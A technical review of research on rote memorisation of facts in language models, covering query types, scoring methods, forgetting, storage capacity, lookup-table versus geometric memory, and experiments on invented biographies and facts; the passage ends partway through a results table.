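# Rote memorisation of facts in large language models, and whether memorised facts support generalisation

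## Memorised facts and the queries that test them

Rote memorisation means training a language model on the same fact, in the same form, until the model reproduces it. A model trained often enough on the sentence "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" will complete "Gene Finley's mother is" with the right name every time. It may or may not be able to answer a question that words the fact differently, name Cody Ross's child, or work out where Gene Finley's mother went to school after separate training on Cody Ross's education.

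Researchers disagree about how much generalisation to expect from memorised facts. An old view in machine learning treats verbatim memorisation as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits the examples it saw but misses the pattern behind them. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) quotes this view's slogan, "generalization begins where memorization ends", and argues against it. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the view, and treats memorised facts as material that later training can use.

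### How a fact gets into a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion trained numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

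During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and nobody has to label the facts in it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", which a model can complete reliably only if its weights link the book to Virginia Woolf.

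Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller dataset chosen for a specific purpose. It uses the same kind of correction as pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts (the text a user gives the model) with desired responses, and the algorithm corrects the model only on the response tokens.

An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so a model that trains for 20 epochs on a list of facts is trained on each fact 20 times. Developers of large models often stop pretraining after one or two epochs, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the belief that memorisation harms a model. Experiments on rote memorisation deliberately train for many more epochs.

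### Facts as triples

To study single facts, researchers need a way to write a fact down that does not depend on any one sentence. The usual choice is the triple, which consists of one subject, one relation and one object:

- (Gene Finley, mother, Cody Ross)
- (Cody Ross, educated at, Redwood University)

The same triple can take many forms in English. "The mother of Gene Finley is Cody Ross" expresses the fact in the first line, and so does the question "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" with its answer. An experimenter can therefore train a model on one wording and test it on another.

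*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) calls a fact atomic if it can't be derived from the other facts in the dataset. Both triples are atomic. The fact that Gene Finley's mother went to Redwood University is not, because it follows from the two triples together. A model can only get an atomic fact right by having stored it or by luck, but it could get a derived fact right through either storage or inference, so a test of inference has to rule out storage.

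*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim from factual memorisation. A model has memorised a training text verbatim if it can produce the rest exactly when given the start. Factual memorisation means that it can give the content in other words, for instance by answering a question about something that appeared only in a news article it was trained on. Rote training aims at verbatim memorisation, and whether factual memorisation comes with it is disputed.

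Some experiments also remove the language that expresses the relation. Wu and colleagues replace "mother" with an invented, meaningless symbol, which they call a key token, so that the model memorises something like "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". The key token stands for the relation while the model memorises the pairs.

### Five kinds of query

The Finley family is enough to show the main tests, in rough order of difficulty.

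| Query | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sentence | "Gene Finley's mother is" | Cody Ross |
| New wording | "Which woman gave birth to Gene Finley?" | Cody Ross |
| Held-out fact | "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", after a later training stage that used this question only for other children | Cody Ross |
| Reversal query | "Who is Cody Ross's child?" | Gene Finley |
| Two-hop query | "Which school did Gene Finley's mother attend?" | Redwood University |

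Completing the trained sentence shows little more than that the fact is in the model's weights in some form. A reworded prompt still goes from child to mother but changes the surrounding words. Wu and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard, requiring the model to retrieve every fact of a relation under every wording in the test set, and not to produce the object after a prompt that doesn't concern the relation. The second condition matters because a model that wrote "Cody Ross" after any mention of Gene Finley would pass every test of new wordings without having learned that Ross is Finley's mother.

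In a held-out test, a fact is held out of a particular training stage, though the model may have seen it in another. Suppose a model memorises a hundred pairs of children and mothers, and a later stage teaches it the question "Who is this child's mother?" for fifty of them. Gene Finley is among the other fifty. The model has seen the fact about him, but never together with the question, so a correct answer means that what it learned about the question from other families carries over to his. The two-phase experiment of Wu and colleagues relies on this test. They rank it as easier than a new wording when the model has been trained on the question, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the order of the table.

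A reversal query gives the object of a fact and asks for the subject. People find this easy, but a model trained on the fact in only one direction often cannot answer. This failure is called the reversal curse, after *The Reversal Curse* (2023).

A two-hop query requires chaining two facts. The entity that links them, here Cody Ross, is called the bridge entity, and the question describes her ("Gene Finley's mother") without naming her. The test is valid only if Gene Finley and Redwood University never occur together in the training text. Otherwise the model could store that pair directly and answer without using the bridge entity.

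### Facts in the prompt, and steps on the page

All of these queries assume that the fact is in the model's weights. An experimenter can instead put the fact in context by typing "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" into the prompt, directly above the question. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever the model picked up there is gone when the conversation ends. A fact in the weights lasts, but the model has to retrieve it with only the question as a cue.

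*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model the same information through fine-tuning and through the prompt. If a model can name Cody Ross's child when the sentence is in the prompt but not when the sentence is only in its weights, then it can reverse the relation, and the failure lies in how training stored the fact or how the model retrieves it. Without the comparison, one could easily mistake this failure for an inability to reverse the relation.

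With two-hop queries, it also matters whether the model may write before it answers. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model might write that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross and that Cody Ross went to Redwood University, then answer "Redwood University". In latent reasoning, it must name the school immediately and combine any facts inside the network. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) instruct the model either to answer step by step or to answer directly with no other text before or after.

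Answering a two-hop query with written reasoning is quite different from answering it without. Once the model has written "Cody Ross", the name is in context, and the rest is a one-step question about where Cody Ross went to school. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) conjectures that writing out the bridge entity is the main reason written reasoning does so much better. A score on two-hop queries is therefore of very little use unless one knows whether the model was free to write out intermediate steps. Many current models write such steps by default, so an experimenter who wants to measure latent reasoning has to prevent it.

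### Why the families are invented

Gene Finley is a fictional person, which makes him useful for testing memorisation because facts about him should not appear in a model's pretraining data. When a model correctly names the capital of France, nobody can tell how often the answer appeared in that data, or in which wordings and directions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observe in *The Future of Facts* that the sheer volume of training data makes this count hard to estimate even with full access to it.

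Two-hop queries are the hardest to interpret, because a model can answer them correctly without combining two facts. Balesni and colleagues use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model might go from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, or it might have stored a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono after reading many pages that mention both. If the query is about an invented family, the pretraining text cannot have supplied the answer, and the experimenter decides which sentences about the family the model sees.

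Researchers invent facts in different ways. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, make up the subjects, then paired them at random with objects from an existing collection of facts, so a real writer may be named as the author of a book that does not exist. In some of their datasets, Lampinen and colleagues went further and replaced the content words with nonsense, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". Researchers can also test a model that has never trained on the invented facts. If it does better than guessing, something in the questions gives the answers away. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave a strong model each question without the fictional document it was based on and, for their multiple-choice tests, kept only the questions the model could not answer.

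The drawback of made-up facts is that models usually learn them late, through fine-tuning on a small, repetitive dataset. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that such facts may differ from those a model absorbs over the whole of pretraining. A failure on made-up facts, such as those about Gene Finley, is therefore good evidence about facts taught this way, but weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining, such as the capital of France.

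### Scoring the answers

Experimenters score answers in several ways, and the scores may disagree. Each method has its own chance level, which is the score expected from a model that has not learned the fact.

Generation accuracy is the share of queries for which the model writes the right answer without being given options. In Wu and colleagues' version, the model produces 50 tokens, always taking the most probable next one, and the answer counts as correct if it contains the name, spelled exactly, whatever else the model writes. Chance accuracy is close to zero because the model could write so many names, but a model that had learned only the list of a hundred mothers, and picked one at random for each child, would be right about one time in a hundred.

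Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of queries for which the model ranks the right answer above a set of wrong ones. The experimenter can test this without showing the model the options, by computing how probable each one is as a continuation of the question and taking the most probable as the model's choice. Chance accuracy is 1 in 4 with four options and 1 in 100 with the 100 options that Wu and colleagues use, so a score well above chance in one study can be no better than chance in another. The choice of wrong options also matters, because a model could find the mother by elimination if all the other options were cities. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues draw the wrong options in their largest dataset from things that stand in the same relation to something else, which in the Finley case would be other children's mothers.

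Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the correct object after the prompt. For a name of several tokens it is a product. If "Cody" and "Ross" are one token each, then

P(Cody Ross | prompt) = P(Cody | prompt) × P(Ross | prompt, Cody)

and a model that gives 0.5 to "Cody" and then 0.8 to "Ross" has an answer probability of 0.4. This measure can register partial learning that accuracy misses, but it has no fixed chance level. One has to ask how probable the model finds wrong answers of the same sort. *The Reversal Curse* applies this test to reversals: the model has failed if the right name is no likelier than random other words or phrases. Balesni and colleagues do something similar with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability and falls as the answer becomes more likely. They shuffle the correct answers among the questions and compute the loss again.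 If the true answers do no better than the shuffled ones, the model may have learned that the answer is a city, but it has not learned which city goes with which person.

The 0.4 in the example would still count as full success in generation, since no other token can be more probable than "Cody" at 0.5, and "Ross" is easily the most probable token after it. A model can also pass a multiple-choice test but fail in generation. If it gives the right mother a probability of 0.001 and each of the 99 wrong names less, it passes the test, but it may write something else when answering freely.

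In another format, the model judges a proposed answer, as in "Is Cody Ross the mother of Gene Finley?" Davidson and colleagues call this verification and distinguish it from generation, much as psychologists distinguish recognising a name from recalling it. The chance score depends on how many of the proposals are false. A model that always agrees scores 0.5 when half are false and 0.9 when only one in ten is, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of the best constant answer from the model's score.

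## How repetition stores facts in a model's weights

A model trained once on "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" can rarely produce the mother's name afterwards. But the training slightly raises the probability it assigns to "Cody Ross", so researchers track that probability across repeated exposures to measure how much of each gain remains by the next one.

### What an exposure leaves behind

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and partly trained versions, and inserted invented passages into the data. In one condition, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart (a step is one update of the weights, after one batch of texts). They tracked the log probability of a key phrase in three contexts: the exact sentence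 from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that drew on several statements in the passage.

Log probability rose right after each exposure in all three contexts, most for the exact sentence and least for the one that drew on several statements. It then fell while the model trained on other text, but part of each gain lasted until the next exposure, so the gains accumulated.

The fading follows a regular curve. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the peak that followed the last exposure, then

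share of the gain lost between t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant a depends on how the fact was taught. In the earliest version of OLMo that they tested, it was 0.26 for the exact sentence after ten identical passages and 0.20 after ten paraphrases. Identical passages raised the probability further at first, but by step 2,000 most of that advantage had gone.

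If a model has lost everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next one comes, it starts from nothing each time. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures that still allows learning the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models do badly on obscure facts however long they train. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a matching pattern in trained models: factual recall rises with model size and with the frequency of the topic. In rote training, by contrast, the gaps are very short, because a list of a hundred facts repeats within a few steps.

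A single exposure leaves a trace that lasts for thousands of updates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked whole documents that appeared only once in the training of OLMo 2, a later model in the family. The trace was at 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper bounds, because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the exposure and missed the true peak.

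### The plateau before recall

OLMo had already trained on about 170 billion tokens when the invented passages were introduced. Models that start from random weights behave differently. *How do language models learn facts?* describes small models of this kind, trained on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models quickly learned which answers were common for each attribute. Their performance then plateaued for a long stretch, no better than that of an ideal model with no information about specific individuals. They began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

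Most language models are transformers, built from attention, which moves information between token positions, and feedforward blocks, or MLPs, which transform the information at each position separately. In the usual account of recall, attention first gathers the parts of a person's name at its last token, feedforward blocks add what the model has stored about that person, and later attention picks out the attribute that the sentence calls for. During training, until attention links the answer to the name, the correction for a wrong answer mostly affects how the model processes irrelevant words and does little to change what it stores about the person.

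To test this, the experimenters restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, presumably because the model could use the frequent ones to develop its recall mechanism. The model then took longer to learn about the rare people, so the best schedule started with a subset of the population and then included everyone.

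Transformers also seem to memorise faster with practice. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, some far more frequent than others. Random bits contain no pattern, so the models could succeed only by memorising. Partway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. After the switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters (trained weights), learned some strings after one presentation.

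The same experiment indicates where the memories are stored. After the switch, the model had forgotten the original strings, but it recalled them at above-chance accuracy when Nguyen and colleagues restored its old feedforward weights and kept the new attention weights. The feedforward weights therefore held information about particular strings, while much of what attention had learned was reusable.

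Chang and colleagues found no such benefit of practice in OLMo, which gained no more from an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. This may be compatible with the experiments on random strings, where the speed-up stopped at a limit that was higher for larger models, because OLMo could have reached its limit before the first measurement. The two studies agree on the effect of model size, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version.

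### What new facts do to old ones

When the biography models were fine-tuned on new people, their recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny feedforward network without attention showed the same collapse. *How do language models learn facts?* therefore locates most of the damage in the feedforward memories. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

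A model can temporarily fail to recall facts that its weights still store. In the main experiment of *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts fell during fine-tuning on new ones and then recovered, although the model never saw the old facts again, so the weights must have retained them. The result depended on the new data. When the experimenters changed only where the new answers lay, the same fine-tuning caused a slow and lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

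Learning new facts by rote repetition makes a model forget more of the facts it already has than learning them from varied examples does. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested this by teaching a model one fact and then ten more in sequence, each either from one repeated statement or from varied examples. Teaching the later facts from varied examples raised retention of the original by 37.6 percentage points. How the model had learned the original mattered much less. With varied examples for the later facts, retention was 47.8% for one method and 44.2% for the other. Some originals also stayed more probable as statements after the model had stopped answering questions about them, which again suggests that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it.

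### How many facts fit

Researchers measure storage in bits. Identifying a person's mother among 100 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated the fewest bits that could account for each model's accuracy. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

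An exposure here means one occurrence of the fact during training, usually in new wording, so the estimate is not specific to rote training. The estimate also depends on the rest of the training data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

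Other methods give different estimates of capacity per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens and measured how much shorter a description of the strings could be made by using the model. They estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bit, but they counted only strings that the model predicted with at least 90% accuracy, which leaves out partial memories. All three studies found that capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

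Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that proportionality. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random triples, showed the models each triple up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that got every triple right. The width needed (the length of the model's internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute earlier estimates to short training and limited tuning.

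Their result may still be consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the slowly growing parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a learned vector for every entity and relation. Random facts can't be compressed, so a handful of attention and feedforward weights could not contain tens of thousands of them. Most of the information must be in the embeddings, and that table grew with the dataset. If the table grows in proportion to the number of facts, the total parameter count grows at least as fast. When the feedforward block has to store the facts, its parameter count grows with them too. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block can hold F facts with on the order of F log F feedforward parameters.

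Capacity also affects whether memorisation gets in the way of generalisation. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When the data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less and relied more on patterns that carry over to new text. This gives some support to the old slogan that generalisation begins where memorisation ends, because a shortage of space seems to push the model towards general patterns. But a network with room to spare can also find structure in memorised facts, because of how it stores them.

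### Associative memory: a table of pairs

The standard picture is associative memory, in which the weights act as a lookup table. Each entity u has an embedding Φ(u), a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. For simplicity, suppose there is only one relation. The model scores v as an answer to u by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where W is a matrix of weights and the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) treats the embeddings in such a memory as fixed and only the matrix as trainable. Training then makes W into a sum over the trained pairs (x, y):

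W = Σ Φ(x) Φ(y)ᵀ

Each term is a matrix made by multiplying every number in Φ(x) by every number in Φ(y). In the simplest case, each exposure to a pair adds a small multiple of that pair's term to W. Repetition makes the term larger, which raises the score of the right answer.

Substituting W into the score gives

score(u, v) = Σ (Φ(u) · Φ(x)) × (Φ(y) · Φ(v))

where the dot is the dot product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way. The usual assumption is that embeddings are random or at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any other is 0, or close to it. A term then contributes only if x is u and y is v, that is, only if u and v were themselves a trained pair.

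In a chain of four people, a–b–c–d, each person is followed by their mother. If the model trains on every neighbouring pair in both directions, the pair a–b scores 1. The pairs a–c and a–d both score 0, because the only term that begins with a ends with b, and b is at right angles to both c and d. The table therefore gives a's grandmother the same score as a stranger.

The table contains enough information to find the grandmother. Applying W twice, as Φ(a)ᵀ W W Φ(c), gives 1, because the first lookup leads from a to b and the second from b to c. But the network has to learn to perform the second lookup, and training on single pairs doesn't teach it to.

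### Geometric memory: a map of positions

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a different form of storage. In geometric memory, the embeddings are no longer arbitrary labels. Training moves them, and in the simplest version the score is just the dot product of two learned positions:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

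Entities that are close in the whole network of facts end up in similar positions, whether or not they ever occurred together.

The chain shows how this can happen. Its adjacency matrix is a four-by-four table with a 1 for each neighbouring pair and a 0 everywhere else. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The two largest eigenvalues here are about 1.618 and 0.618. Their eigenvectors each contain one number per person, so multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every person two coordinates:

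- a = (0.473, 0.473)
- b = (0.765, 0.292)
- c = (0.765, −0.292)
- d = (0.473, −0.473)

The dot product of a and b is 0.473 × 0.765 + 0.473 × 0.292, or about 0.50. The dot products of the other pairs are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Steps apart | Score in the lookup table | Score from positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| a–c | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| a–d | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

The scores from positions follow distance along the chain, although no training example contained a and c together. All four eigenvectors, combined with their eigenvalues, would reproduce the table of ones and zeros exactly. The scores reflect distance because they use only the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which keep the broad layout of the chain and drop the detail that sharply separates direct neighbours from all other pairs.

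However, the score of the true pair a–b has fallen from 1 to 0.50, and b now scores 0.67 with itself, more than with either neighbour. (Real networks usually learn to suppress such self-matches.) Noroozizadeh and colleagues accordingly describe retrieval from a lookup table as precise and retrieval from a geometry as approximate. They add that a geometric memory might invent associations and might be harder to edit, because moving one entity changes its relation to many others.

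### The path-star experiment

To test whether trained models use such a geometry, they built a task that should be extremely hard for a model that stores facts as a lookup table. The task uses path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central root, each ending in a leaf. They trained a transformer from scratch for each of three main graphs, which had 5,000 paths of length 5, 10,000 of length 6 and 10,000 of length 10.

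The training data mixed edge examples and path examples. In edge examples, the prompt was a node and the answer was one of its neighbours. These covered every edge of the graph in both directions, so the model memorised the whole graph as atomic facts. In path examples, the prompt was a leaf and the answer was the full path from the root to that leaf. The model saw path examples for 75% of the leaves and was tested on the other 25%. It had memorised every edge on the test paths but had never seen a complete test path.

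The first step away from the root is the hard one, because the model has to choose among thousands of branches knowing only the leaf. A random guess is right one time in 5,000 or 10,000. After that, each node on the path has only one onward neighbour. With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path backwards from leaf to root, one lookup at a time, before writing anything. This should be very hard to learn, because a partly correct chain of lookups gets no more credit than a wrong one, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the length of the path.

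Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that the models still reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, and scored well above chance where they were not perfect. When the researchers trained a model on only the first step of each path, it still learned to choose the right branch for unseen leaves, again with up to 100% accuracy. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, gave similar results.

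A simple explanation is geometric. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, the model can pick the neighbour of the root that best matches the leaf, which takes one comparison however long the path is. The embeddings did show this pattern, with a leaf closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths. When the experimenters froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the model failed the task even after 50,000 epochs.

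On the same kind of task, transformers that received a fresh graph in the prompt with each question stayed at chance, even on graphs of only 2, 10 or 20 paths. This is an unusual case in which a model does better with facts in its weights than with facts in context. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the in-context model must handle a new graph every time, while the other model has thousands of epochs to organise a single one.

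### Why the geometry is hard to explain

The same geometry appeared in models trained on edges alone, without path examples to reward them for relating distant nodes. Memorising the separate edges was enough to make that geometry usable, since one of these models briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths when it was later fine-tuned on the first step, though its accuracy then deteriorated.

Limited capacity does not explain the geometry either. Small networks with frozen embeddings had enough capacity to memorise the edges of small test graphs as a table. When the embeddings were trainable, the same networks formed a geometry, even without weight decay or dropout, two standard techniques that discourage a network from relying on large or highly specific weights. This is the main difference from the findings of Morris and colleagues, in which general patterns took over only once the data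 exceeded the model's capacity.

On the small graphs, training took much longer to find the geometry than the lookup table. A wide network with frozen embeddings formed the lookup table in two steps, while a geometry took a hundred or more.

The remaining explanation, that training tends towards the shortest description of the data, does not fit path-star graphs well, because their edges follow no pattern that would let one be inferred from the others. A table's size depends on the number of edges and a map's size on the number of nodes, and these numbers are almost equal in a path-star graph. The researchers estimate that the table is at most about twice as complex as the map, and sometimes no more complex.

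Noroozizadeh and colleagues can explain part of what happens in a simpler model, which has only an embedding layer and an output layer that shares its weights. Training this model gradually removes all but the top few eigenvectors, even when the embeddings have far more dimensions than they need. The model has no separate matrix for storing a table, and its geometry is cleaner than a transformer's. They conjecture that transformers store a mixture of map and table. They say it is still unclear why the map predominates in deeper networks.

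Their case is strongest against the idea that one of these pressures is necessary, but it doesn't show that training conditions are irrelevant. The tests of space and speed used very small graphs, and on one of these a network with large random starting embeddings and a low learning rate learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay or dropout moved it back towards a geometry. Two models can therefore memorise the same facts perfectly and still differ in what they can infer from them.

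### How far the result reaches

These experiments use small models trained from scratch on graphs whose nodes are single symbols joined by one kind of link. In natural language, names are spread over several tokens and sentences express many relations in many ways, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to ordinary text. On harder graphs, where every path branched repeatedly on the way to its leaves, accuracy stayed above chance but dropped sharply if the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

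A geometry can also help only where facts connect. A hundred unrelated pairs of children and mothers form no paths longer than a single pair, so a lookup table describes them well. The facts in the chain a–b–c–d connect because they share people. Cody Ross likewise connects two facts when the model learns both whose mother she is and where she studied.

On the large path-star graphs, the model had to be trained on each edge in both directions to succeed. A model that saw only edges leading away from the root struggled to write paths in either direction, and one that saw only edges leading towards the root could not write paths away from it. The researchers connect this with the reversal curse, though they could not tell whether missing reverse edges disrupt the geometry or only the model's ability to retrieve from it. On the small graphs, a geometry formed even when the model saw edges in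 only one direction.

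## Evidence that repetition alone leaves facts hard to use

A model can recite a text perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it, which is the main evidence for the view that memorisation limits a model. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the best-known demonstration in 2023, when they trained models on invented biographies.

### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

The researchers invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. In the basic dataset, each person had one six-sentence biography. The facts always came in the same order, and the person's full name appeared only in the first sentence.

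The researchers trained a small transformer on these biographies for 540 passes, until it could predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. It had memorised everyone's biography, yet it answered only 9.7% of the held-out questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

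More varied biographies made a huge difference.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, facts in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with the facts shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling helped more than rewording, so the fixed wording was only part of the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause with probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal state at a given point in the text. When the model had seen one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model was apparently using earlier details, such as the birth date and university, as its cue, but a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had seen five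 shuffled and reworded biographies per person, the probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the text had given any of them, so the model had attached the facts to the name.

A single sentence such as "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" leaves less room for this mistake, because only the name and the relation come before the answer. The nearest equivalent in the biographies is the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Held-out accuracy for birth dates was 33%, better than for the other facts but still poor.

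Uniform wording doesn't always make a fact unusable. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect.

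A model can thus learn how to store facts about some people from the biographies of others. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model that memorises word by word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge", but in their own results this holds only for training data that is uniform throughout. Wu and colleagues also found a more favourable result in a two-phase experiment that followed rote memorisation with a different kind of training.

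### More repetition or more variety

Training on biographies doesn't quite test rote memorisation, because a biography contains several facts in a fixed order. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching single invented facts to pretrained Qwen3 models. For each fact, they trained a model on either one statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples. One fact was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts below −10 °C. Some questions tested recall of the fact, in familiar or new words. Others required the model to use it, for instance by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside.

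The researchers graded each answer both strictly, on whether it answered the question, and leniently, on whether it contained the right fact. When models were trained on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models often produced the fact without answering the question. When they were trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact, although the model still answered direct questions well, even in new wordings.

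Some of the varied examples stated consequences of the fact, which might have given the model practice at the harder questions. To rule this out, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on 24 different questions and restatements that covered only the fact itself. The gap still shrank, from 27.4 points to 5.4.

Qwen3's success with new wordings contrasts with the biography result, probably because Qwen3 had already learned during pretraining how to associate facts with names, much as the biography model did from the celebrities. For a pretrained model, then, repetition seems to be enough to answer direct questions about a fact but not to use it in other ways.

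Training on repeated statements also makes a model forget more of the facts it learned earlier. Over a sequence of 20 facts, strict accuracy on the earlier ones was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. When a model had learned a fact by repetition but now failed every question about it, 69% of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact. However, repeating one statement changes the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

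In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models that saw facts in highly varied contexts were less accurate at first but later overtook the others, while most models that saw very little variety hardly improved with more training. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repetition helps a model acquire new knowledge and that paraphrasing helps further. Replacing some of the repeats with texts that present the same knowledge from other angles improved both recall and understanding, with the number of training tokens held constant.

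Each repeated passage takes the place of a text from which the model might have learned more. How much this matters depends on the material. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the share of mathematics or wiki text in the training data constant and replaced unique passages with repeated ones. Using each mathematics passage four times instead of once barely raised the loss on new text, but results for wiki text got much worse when passages were used more than twice.

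Large models trained on ordinary text also sometimes fail to use facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that frontier models' factual errors come mainly from failing to recall stored facts. These failures were concentrated in rare facts and reversal queries.

### Words that occur together

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that whether ten paraphrases make a fact more usable depends on what the paraphrases have in common. The researchers invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. Andoria's capital, for example, was Copperton, which was famous for its lion.

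One set of training texts stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other set only implied each fact through a temporary attribute. An example with real places might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. France appears equally often with all three cities, so a model cannot identify the capital from how often the words appear together.

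After training on the plain statements, models gave "Copperton" about the same high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". They seemed to have learned mainly that the words occur together. After training on the texts that implied the fact, models gave the name a much lower probability when "not" was added.

The table gives the scores of Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, in per cent. It had to answer without written reasoning.

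| Task | Plain statements | Implying texts |
|---|---|---|
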